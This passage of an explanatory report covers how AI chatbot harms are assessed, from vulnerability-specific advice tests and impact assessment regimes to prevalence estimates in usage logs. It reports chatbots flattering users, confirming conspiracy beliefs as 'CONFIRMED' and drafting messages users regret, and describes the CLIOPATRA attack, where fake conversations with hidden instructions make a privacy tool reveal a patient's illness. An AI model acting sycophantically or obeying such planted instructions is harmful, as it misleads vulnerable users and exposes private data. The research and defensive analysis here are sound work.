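| Finance, medium vulnerability | 4.90 | 4.36 | 4.65 |
| Finance, high vulnerability | 3.22 | 2.86 | 3.04 |
| Health, no profile | 5.08 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| Health, low vulnerability | 5.36 | 5.12 | 5.33 |
| Health, medium vulnerability | 4.54 | 4.01 | 4.18 |
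| Health, high vulnerability | 3.03 | 2.82 | 2.88 |

On this scale 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". An average over all users would hide the difference between vulnerability levels. If 60% of the people asking GPT-5 about money had low vulnerability, 30% medium and 10% high, the average score would be 5.25, slightly better than the score without a profile, even though the highly vulnerable users received advice rated 3.22.

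One of the invented clients, a 17-year-old girl who has recently regained weight after anorexia, asks the question about losing weight. The answer is to eat fewer calories than she burns, weigh herself once or twice a week and measure her waist every fortnight. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but for her it could trigger a relapse. The suggestion that anyone with a history of disordered eating should see a professional comes only at the very end.

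A second case is less convincing. A single father with unstable earnings of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The model suggests putting it in a savings account while he thinks. Kempermann and colleagues object that he would lose money, since his debt costs over 20% a year and savings earn about 4%. But he would lose only a little under $50 for each month he delays, and the next step in the same answer is to pay off high-interest debt. Their stronger objection is that the answer is full of terms such as "T-bills" and "CD ladder", which might put him off acting.

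A real user might have mentioned her illness. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They ordered the facts either by how relevant professionals thought they were or by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to mention them. The two orders produced similar results, because people mostly said they would mention what the professionals wanted to know. With five facts, the gap between the scores with and without a profile narrowed for highly vulnerable clients, from nearly two points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance and from just over two points to 1.3 or 1.4 in health.

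The researchers conclude that users' own disclosures are not enough, but their method may have caused part of the remaining gap. Their instructions allowed the AI judge to score highly vulnerable clients one point lower than its scoring rules implied, and clients of low vulnerability one point higher. This could account for about half of the original gap and all of the remaining gap in finance. The adjustment did not apply to clients of medium vulnerability, so it cannot explain their results. Their health scores still fell by between half a point and a full point once the judge had the profile, so the basic finding probably holds, though its size is uncertain.

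Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts, and nobody acted on the advice. Like the career-advice test, the study combines evidence about what models write with a prediction of the consequences. The prediction is better informed than one about an average user because it is based on a particular person.

### What a test before release can establish

For *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society in early 2024. It concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model, or a product built on it, is safe in real conditions. It argued that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum", because safety depends on the users, the interface, the tools the model can reach and the setting it operates in. The released product may also differ from the model that evaluators tested.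 Even a little further training on specialised data can change a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safeguards.

The usual reply is that no other evidence is available before release. Weidinger and colleagues describe this problem as Collingridge's dilemma, after the writer David Collingridge. Early evidence about a technology is less accurate, but the technology is harder to change by the time better evidence arrives. Time for testing before release is also limited. In 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Its most intensive testing, which could include studies with human participants, took several weeks. It said that human studies were not practical for every capability of concern.

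The reply is right that early tests are needed but wrong that nothing else is available. A company can recruit volunteers to use an unreleased chatbot, as in the manipulation experiments, or try it in one hospital before offering it to all. It can also look at what happened with similar technologies. None of this will show how a chatbot affects people over five years, or how it affects a society in which most people use one. But a company that tests only the model usually does so by choice, often because of a release date it set itself.

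The Ada Lovelace Institute also calls laboratory tests valuable, and wants evaluators to combine them with tests in particular settings, incident reporting and monitoring after release. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much weight to give a good laboratory result, which depends on the harm.

If skilled testers cannot get a model to help make a pathogen, that is good evidence, though not proof, that other users can't either. Testers cannot rule out most harms to ordinary users in this way, because every chatbot can flatter, give poor financial advice or keep a lonely person talking. They can measure how often a model does these things in realistic conversations, but a low rate does not show that users are unharmed.

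A bad result can be more useful than a good one when it shows a developer what to fix. A developer who reads the weight-loss answer can see without a trial that the warning about eating disorders should come before the instructions, and she can move it before release. She would have to study readers to find out whether a girl recovering from anorexia would then stop reading.

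## Impact assessments made before deployment

An impact assessment made before deployment consists mostly of forecasts about how people will respond to an AI system, written early enough for someone to act on them. For example, a developer might forecast how people will read an answer if a warning is moved to the top. Canada, the European Union, the Council of Europe and the international standards bodies have each published a procedure for making these assessments.

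### From description to review date

Suppose a government department wants an AI assistant to read each disability benefit application and its medical evidence, then suggest to an official whether the applicant qualifies. Whichever impact assessment procedure the department follows, its assessor will go through roughly the same steps.

The assessor first describes what the assistant receives, what it produces, who sees the output and how officials handled the work before. An assistant that advises an official needs a different assessment from one that approves clear cases by itself, even if both use the same model.

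She then lists the people affected. Only the officials use the assistant, but the applicants have the most to lose, and some have relatives who depend on the money. She identifies possible harms for each group. The assistant might misread the medical letters of people whose symptoms come and go, and officials might stop reading files closely once they find that its suggestions are usually right.

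Next she rates each harm. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides severity into *scale* (how serious the harm is), *scope* (how many people suffer it, and for how long) and *reversibility* (how far they can get back to where they were), and adds *probability*. If 50,000 people apply each year, the assistant wrongly suggests refusing 2% of them, and officials catch 60% of those mistakes, then 400 people a year are wrongly refused. A successful appeal restores the money but not a home that someone lost while waiting, so the harm is only partly reversible. A one-week delay for all 50,000 would be wider in scope but much smaller in scale, and arithmetic can't settle which harm is worse. The Council of Europe lets each organisation decide how to combine the ratings, but suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many.

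The assessor then chooses measures in the order of preference given in the same guidance: avoid the harm, then reduce it, then restore the people affected, and finally compensate them. The department could avoid some wrongful refusals by letting the assistant suggest only approvals. It could make others less likely by requiring officials to record their own view before they see the suggestion.

Someone senior then has to decide whether to go ahead with the system. HUDERIA brings part of this decision forward with its "zero questions", which include whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the available data are good enough. These are worth answering before the department signs a contract, because after signing it will almost always decide to go ahead.

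Finally, the assessor sets a date for review. If she predicted 400 wrongful refusals a year, a reviewer can compare that figure with the number of appeals that applicants win. A vaguer prediction, such as "some risk of error", would be consistent with almost any result.

### Who has to do it

Canada's procedure is the oldest of the four and the only one that is already binding. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department planning such a system must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose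 score sets an impact level from I to IV. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Peer review is required from Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that since 2023 departments have had to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch.

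The EU AI Act's *Article 27* requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before the first use of certain "high-risk" systems. The duty falls on the *deployer*, which is the organisation using the system, rather than on the company that built it. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry one out for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include deciding who gets benefits. So must firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment has six parts:

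- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval before launch, and it sets no level of risk at which a deployer must stop.

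The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that launches an assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without an assessment.

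The same law lets deployers meet parts of the duty by referring to the data protection assessment they may already have made under EU privacy law. The digital rights network EDRi credits the law with preserving rights assessments despite pressure to weaken them, but warns in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this option could become a shortcut that narrows them to data protection. The law permits a cross-reference only where the earlier assessment already meets the obligation, and the effect of that condition will depend on how closely the authorities read what they receive. For example, a description of who may open an applicant's medical file would not show whether people with fluctuating symptoms are more likely to lose their benefits.

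HUDERIA is voluntary guidance for public bodies and companies from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements: an analysis of risks in context, consultation with affected people, a fuller assessment of impacts, and a mitigation plan. An organisation may stop after the first if it finds no significant risk. Unusually, HUDERIA prompts assessors to consider cumulative effects, such as whether a system could do wider damage in combination with others like it. In principle, this could identify the kind of harm that the job applicants suffered when they all used the same chatbot.

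ISO/IEC 42005:2025, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is also guidance. It is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and covers effects on individuals, groups and society. It advises on when to assess a system, who should approve the result, and how to document intended uses, foreseeable misuse, benefits and harms. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance for sensitive uses that need closer scrutiny. Large companies may find it the easiest of the four to adopt because it fits alongside the ISO standards many already follow for managing AI. For the same reason, they can apply it without anyone outside the company seeing the result.

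| Procedure | Who must use it | What the assessor produces | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal institutions that automate administrative decisions | Answers to 106 questions, and a score | Safeguards that depend on the score; publication |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers, from December 2027 | Six descriptions | Notice to a national authority |
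| HUDERIA | Nobody | A risk analysis and a mitigation plan | Whatever the organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | A documented assessment | The organisation's own approval and review |

### Scoring the benefits assistant

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The last column of the table below gives invented scores for the benefits assistant.

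| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 90 |

The assistant scores 90 out of 169, or 53%. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. The score puts the assistant at Level III, so an official must make every final decision.

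However, a department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 out of 77, may deduct 15% from its risk score. With 62 points, the assistant's score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. A single point, perhaps for one more consultation, could therefore determine whether the department must keep a human in charge of every refusal. Consultations and audit trails do not make a wrongful refusal any less serious for the person refused, although it is reasonable to reward good safeguards so that departments have more reason to adopt them.

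It is harder to defend the rule that a department must choose the option with the lowest score when it doesn't know the answer to a question. Suppose that 6 of the assistant's 90 points come from questions about its effects on people with particular disabilities. A department that never looked into those effects would score 84, or 49.7%, and reach Level II without any deduction. It would face lighter requirements than a department that had investigated and found a problem. The rule does little damage when departments first complete the form, at the start of the design phase, because many answers don't exist yet. But they must complete it again before the system goes into production, and by then an unknown answer ought to count against them.

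The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the Treasury Board weighted each question by its relative significance, and that using personal data raises the score. Questions about data now carry slightly more points than questions about impact. A system that scored the maximum on impact and decision and zero elsewhere would get 60 out of 169 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. No real system would score like that, but the calculation shows how far the total reflects a project's technical and administrative features rather than its possible effects on people.

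Real assessments can score far lower than the invented one. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage Employment Insurance work gives a risk score of 30, which would be 18% of today's maximum. That score put the system at Level I, so it needed no peer review.

### Chatbots without a single use

All these procedures begin with a description of what the system is for. A general-purpose chatbot has no such description, or has one too broad to be useful. The same person may ask it about a tax form and about leaving her husband. The assessor can't list the people affected by "answering questions", and she can't rate the severity of a wrong answer without knowing the question. Assessing 500 common uses at two days each would take her about four years, and the company would have replaced the model several times by then.

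The law has similar gaps. Canada's directive covers administrative decisions, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that a citizen consults at home. Article 27 doesn't apply either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a woman follows a chatbot's bad advice about her medicines, no deployer was required to assess the risk to her. The Act separately requires companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", but that is different from working out how a model will affect a particular group of people in a particular setting.

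The procedures work better once an organisation uses a chatbot for a specific task. A department that builds its benefits assistant on a general-purpose model can describe the applicants, the officials and the decision. The difficulty returns if its officials start pasting applications into an ordinary chatbot to save time. That use might well support an administrative decision, but nobody would have assessed it because it was never planned as a system.

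A chatbot company could still assess a single change instead of the whole product, such as letting the chatbot remember past conversations or admitting users under 18. Each change has a purpose, a launch date and possible harms the company can list in advance. With memory, for example, a user might rely more heavily on the chatbot for companionship. The company would miss harms that depend on uses it had not imagined, and would have to look for those in actual use.

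### Impacts and harms

Even where a system has a single use, the assessor may measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues distinguish between harms, which people suffer, and impacts, which are constructs that institutions use to evaluate harms. Airport noise keeps nearby residents awake, for example, but the assessor records decibels because engineers can measure them and regulators can set limits on them. Developers, officials, experts and affected people all help decide which measures will count. If the affected people have little say, the others may choose measures that are easy to collect but miss the actual harms.

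The department would probably measure the benefits assistant's errors by comparing its suggestions with officials' past decisions. If those officials used to disbelieve people with chronic fatigue, an assistant that copied them would have a low measured error rate but would still suggest refusing these people's claims.

Assessments need constructs because an official has to be able to check a claim, and "people will suffer" is too vague to check. This need doesn't answer the criticism from Metcalf and colleagues. They argue that someone has to keep comparing the measures with what people suffer, and that the people affected should help choose the measures, but they don't propose giving up measurement. HUDERIA partly addresses their criticism by including consultation, though organisations are free to skip it.

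In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that regulators must rely on companies' knowledge of their own systems, and so can't avoid giving companies discretion in how they assess them. Companies will use that discretion under pressure to make money and avoid legal liability. For example, an engineer's written warning that a system may discriminate against older applicants is useful, but could later be used against the company in court. Selbst therefore expects that, in the short term, assessments will struggle to make companies deal with harms early. He still thinks they are worth requiring, because even imperfect assessments can teach policymakers how companies build and test their systems, and writing them regularly may gradually change what engineers regard as normal.

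Government departments face pressure from backlogs and ministers, much as companies face pressure from shareholders. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out. Publishing the assessments helps because it exposes a department's reasoning to people who don't share its incentives, though it helps less if the published form contains little reasoning.

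### A completed assessment and the people it concerned

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares one completed Canadian assessment with applicants' accounts. Canada's immigration department uses an automated system to sort applications for temporary visas from abroad by complexity. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an applicant or make a final decision, and they don't see the system's analysis. Partly for these reasons, the department rated the system Level II and its effect on rights and freedoms "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions invited a long written answer. In its answers, the department mentioned documents on bias testing and audit trails but repeatedly noted that they were not public.

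The researchers also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three of the 42 groups, containing about 5% of the posts, were specifically about these visas. One applicant had C$1,500 and only wanted to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. He was told in his refusal letter that his funds were insufficient, and his friend asked the forum, "Is this not enough?" Others compared waiting times, which one said had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but they had been refused visas, and she was afraid that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture the consequences of waiting and uncertainty.

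They make a good case that the form covered different issues from the ones applicants raised. They have much less evidence that the sorting system harmed anyone. Officers wrote the refusals, waits could have grown for many other reasons, and people who post about their visas are more likely than others to have had trouble with them. The system may even have shortened the average wait, though faster approvals for simple cases could also leave complicated ones further behind. A department could investigate that with its own records. The questionnaire does cover how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed, so there was at least some room to consider how a refusal or a long wait would affect a family.

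It is harder to find out whether assessments change what departments do, but there is one small piece of evidence from the visa system. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the system and recommended experimenting with more complex types of model. In response, the department said it kept its existing type, a decision tree, because it was easier to explain.

Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that the Globe and Mail found in the directive's early days that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* now holds others, including assessments of systems for veterans' disability and mental health benefits. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board team has also changed the requirements and the scoring,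 and calls the process a work in progress. But readers can learn little from a published assessment about how it influenced the system. If a department dropped a dangerous feature because of the questionnaire, it would publish an assessment of the system without that feature, and readers wouldn't know about the change. If a department abandoned a project, its assessment might never be published.

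Canadian government departments complete the impact assessment questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and once before production, and publish the second as the final version. Publishing both would take little extra work and would let researchers see which answers had changed and ask why.

### Reviews after release

Canada's procedure has the firmest review requirement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to review and update each assessment on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Under Article 27, a deployer must update its assessment when it considers that one of the six parts has changed or is out of date, but there is no fixed date for checking. Duties to report serious incidents are separate. HUDERIA recommends a plan for reassessing the system until it is retired,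 more often where conditions change quickly. ISO/IEC 42005 also advises continued monitoring and review.

A review of the paperwork may not involve new testing. Canada's procedure comes closest to requiring further tests, because departments must test their systems and monitor outcomes at every impact level. Article 27 requires only that the deployer update the information, and the other two procedures are voluntary. Suppose that, a year after launch, most of the people who win appeals against the benefits assistant have chronic fatigue. A Canadian department's monitoring should detect this, and its next assessment should record it. But none of the four procedures would require the company that supplied the model to test its next version for the same mistake.

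## Counting possible harms in usage records

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer has records of what people type and how the model replies. The developer can search these records for signs of possible harm, such as a user writing that he can't get through the day without the chatbot. The aim is usually to estimate *prevalence*, the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given sign.

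### From conversations to a rate

The developer draws a random sample of conversations and removes names and other identifying details. A model, called a *classifier*, then rates each conversation against a written definition. People check some of the ratings, and the developer reports the share of the sample that met the definition.

The measured rate of a harm depends on how the harm is defined. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out, among other things, how often it might distort a user's beliefs about reality. They instructed their classifier to ignore role-play that the user knows is fiction, such as a novelist having Claude play a paranoid spy. Using tarot cards as a prompt for reflection doesn't count either, but Claude telling a user that the cards guarantee a good investment does. A stricter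 rule on tarot would have produced a higher rate from the same conversations.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic studies usage records with a tool that it introduced in *Clio* (2024) and now calls Anthropic Insights. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar answers and drops any group with too few conversations or users. A model then writes a short description of each remaining group, and another model checks the descriptions for private information. Researchers see the descriptions and totals but not the conversations.

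*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of this tool. If the tool drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker who knows a patient's age, sex and one symptom can submit 49 fake conversations with the same details, each containing hidden instructions to reveal any disease in the group. The group reaches 50 only if the patient's own conversation joins it, and the published description may then name her illness. In tests on invented medical conversations, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the diseases it named were almost always correct.

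Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when the company was sampling, and the fake conversations would have to be picked at random from a huge number of others. Outside auditors at Imperial College London also failed to identify any user from data that Anthropic released in 2026. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic has started running studies for outside researchers, who could know enough about a study's design to plant conversations.

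According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and the errors are hard to catch because privacy protections prevent anyone from reading the originals. For example, if a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". It also warns that the group descriptions tend to exaggerate, so ordinary agreement may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure prevalence with fixed categories and to use the descriptions only to understand what those categories contain.

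### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of possible distress among ChatGPT users. The third is emotional attachment that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
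| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. The 0.15% with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would be about 1.2 million people a week. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The same rate would now give at least 1.5 million people, but it may no longer hold because both the users and the model have changed.

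These are counts of people who showed signs of distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Someone who tells ChatGPT they are planning suicide may have made the plan before opening the app, and the conversation may help them.

The three user figures also can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. A yearly rate can't be calculated from a weekly one alone. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.15%. If different people showed them each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8% of a fixed group of users. The true figure must lie between the two.

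User and message rates also measure different things. One relevant message in a week is enough to count a user, even if she sends 200 unrelated ones. OpenAI's two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

### When most of the flags are wrong

OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change its figures a lot because these conversations are so rare. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

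Suppose a developer has a million conversations, 100 of which involve signs of psychosis. Its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1,090 conversations, of which only 90, or 8%, are real cases. If the developer reported the share of conversations flagged, its estimate would be 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. The estimate is too high because real cases are rare, not because the classifier is bad. For every real case, there are 9,999 other conversations that it could flag by mistake.

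A developer that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. Call the true rate *p*, the share of real cases that the classifier catches *d*, and the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags *f*. The share that it flags in total is then:

flagged = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (flagged − f) ÷ (d − f)

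In the example, p = (0.10899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, which is the right answer.

However, the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Suppose the developer believes *f* is 0.1% when it is really 0.11%. The classifier will flag about 1,190 conversations, and the formula will give 211 real cases instead of 100. If *f* is really 0.09%, the formula will give minus 11. To measure *f*, the developer might have people check 10,000 conversations without signs of psychosis. The developer would expect the classifier to have wrongly flagged about 10 of them, but by chance the number could easily be 6 or 15, so the measurement would be far too imprecise for this purpose.

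Having people read a sample of the flagged conversations is more efficient. If they read 200 of the 1,090 and found about 17 real cases, the developer could estimate that about 90 of the flagged conversations were real cases. The developer would also have to allow for the cases the classifier missed, which are much harder to find because there are 10 among nearly a million unflagged conversations. And people would have to read the private conversations of users who may be in crisis, which tools like Anthropic's are meant to prevent.

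In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't give its classifier's error rates or say whether it corrected for them. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania is the raw share flagged, the classifier can't be wrongly flagging more than about 0.01% of messages. That rules out an error as large as the one in the example, but most of the flagged messages could still be false alarms.

False alarms can also add up when a developer counts users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 and each user sends 100 messages a week. If the errors are random, about 0.1% of users will have at least one wrongly flagged message that week, which is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. Real errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists, which would reduce the number of users affected. A developer could also require several flagged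 messages before counting anyone, but would then miss people who mention a delusion only once.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for a less obvious harm, which they call *disempowerment*. A user is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks whether her partner is being manipulative. Claude might agree without question, which could give her a false belief (*reality distortion*). It might tell her to put protecting herself ahead of talking to him, a priority she would not have chosen (*value judgement distortion*). Or it might write an angry message that she sends unchanged and later regrets (*action distortion*).

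The researchers couldn't see what users truly valued or what happened to them afterwards, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. By this standard, a visit to a doctor has some potential for disempowerment because the patient relies on the doctor's account of her illness, even though a good doctor does not disempower her.

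The researchers took 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small, cheap model removed those with little relevance, such as requests for code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe". For reality distortion, mild cases include failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and severe cases include confirming a user's belief in a government plot against him. The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely.

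| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potential for disempowerment** | | | |
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Amplifying factors** | | | |
| Vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment to Claude | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
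| Reliance on Claude for daily life | 1 in 150 | about 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The researchers calculate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. If more programmers started using Claude, the overall rate could therefore fall without any change in how Claude discusses relationships.

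Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic took a million conversations and kept one per user, so that heavy users would not dominate, which left about 639,000. Roughly 38,000 of them asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those, or about 0.5% of the 639,000. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, but relationships produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations because people asked about them much more often.

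In Sharma and colleagues' study, the potential for disempowerment generally rose with the severity of each amplifying factor. The share of these conversations in which users seemed to have believed or acted on a distortion also generally rose, and it was most strongly associated with attachment to Claude and treating it as an authority. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. These are only correlations. Loneliness might lead someone both to become attached to Claude and to ask it to make her romantic decisions, without the attachment causing the requests.

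Most users actively asked Claude what to do, or whether they were right, and usually accepted the answer. In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude often told users that their theories were "CONFIRMED", and the users built on them. In cases of action distortion, Claude most often wrote a complete script, sometimes with advice to wait three or four hours before sending the next romantic message.

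The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270), but none of actual value judgement distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these rates are probably minimums, because most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to say so. That is plausible, but they had only a handful of known examples to test this part of the classifier on.

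### How far to trust the rates

To check the main ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. This is reasonable agreement on a difficult task, but it can't establish the false-alarm rate for something that occurs once in 1,300 conversations. The researchers had oversampled severe cases, and all 50 conversations came from users who had chosen to send Anthropic feedback.

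Screening the conversations with a cheaper model first greatly reduced the number of false alarms to expect. If Opus had rated all 1.5 million conversations and wrongly called 0.1% of them severe, it would have made about 1,500 false alarms, more than the 1,140 or so severe cases of reality distortion that it reported. The same error rate on the 110,233 conversations left after screening would produce about 110. But those conversations were the difficult ones, so the error rate was probably higher. At 1%, false alarms would account for nearly all the severe cases. A test on 50 conversations couldn't rule that out, because even if it found no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

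Most of the classifier's errors were off by one level, so many false alarms were probably moderate cases rated severe rather than harmless chats. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases is therefore more reliable than the severe rate alone. In a separate test, the cheaper model erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment. The differences between topics are large enough that they are probably real, though the classifier may also make more mistakes about marriages than about software. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

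### Trends and ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase.

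The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or better models may have changed which conversations people rate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7% with the same 50 conversations. Rated conversations are unusual. In a test, about 22% of them passed the first model's screening, compared with 7% of ordinary ones.

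Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were below average where there were signs that users had actually made distorted value judgements or taken actions that did not fit their values, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation seldom praise it. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they did not know the beliefs were false.

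Ratings matter because developers use human preferences in training. They often train a *preference model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then use its scores to improve the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. They generated 32 answers to each conversation and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So the preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, as the users' ratings might suggest it would, but it did not reduce them either.

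### What the records leave out

A classifier with a fixed definition finds only the harms its authors thought of. OpenAI also has AI judges look through millions of conversations for anything that seems to have affected the user badly, including problems the user doesn't appear to have noticed. This search can reveal new kinds of harm, but it measures prevalence poorly because the judges have no fixed rule for what to count. A developer could use this search to find a problem, then define it and count the cases.

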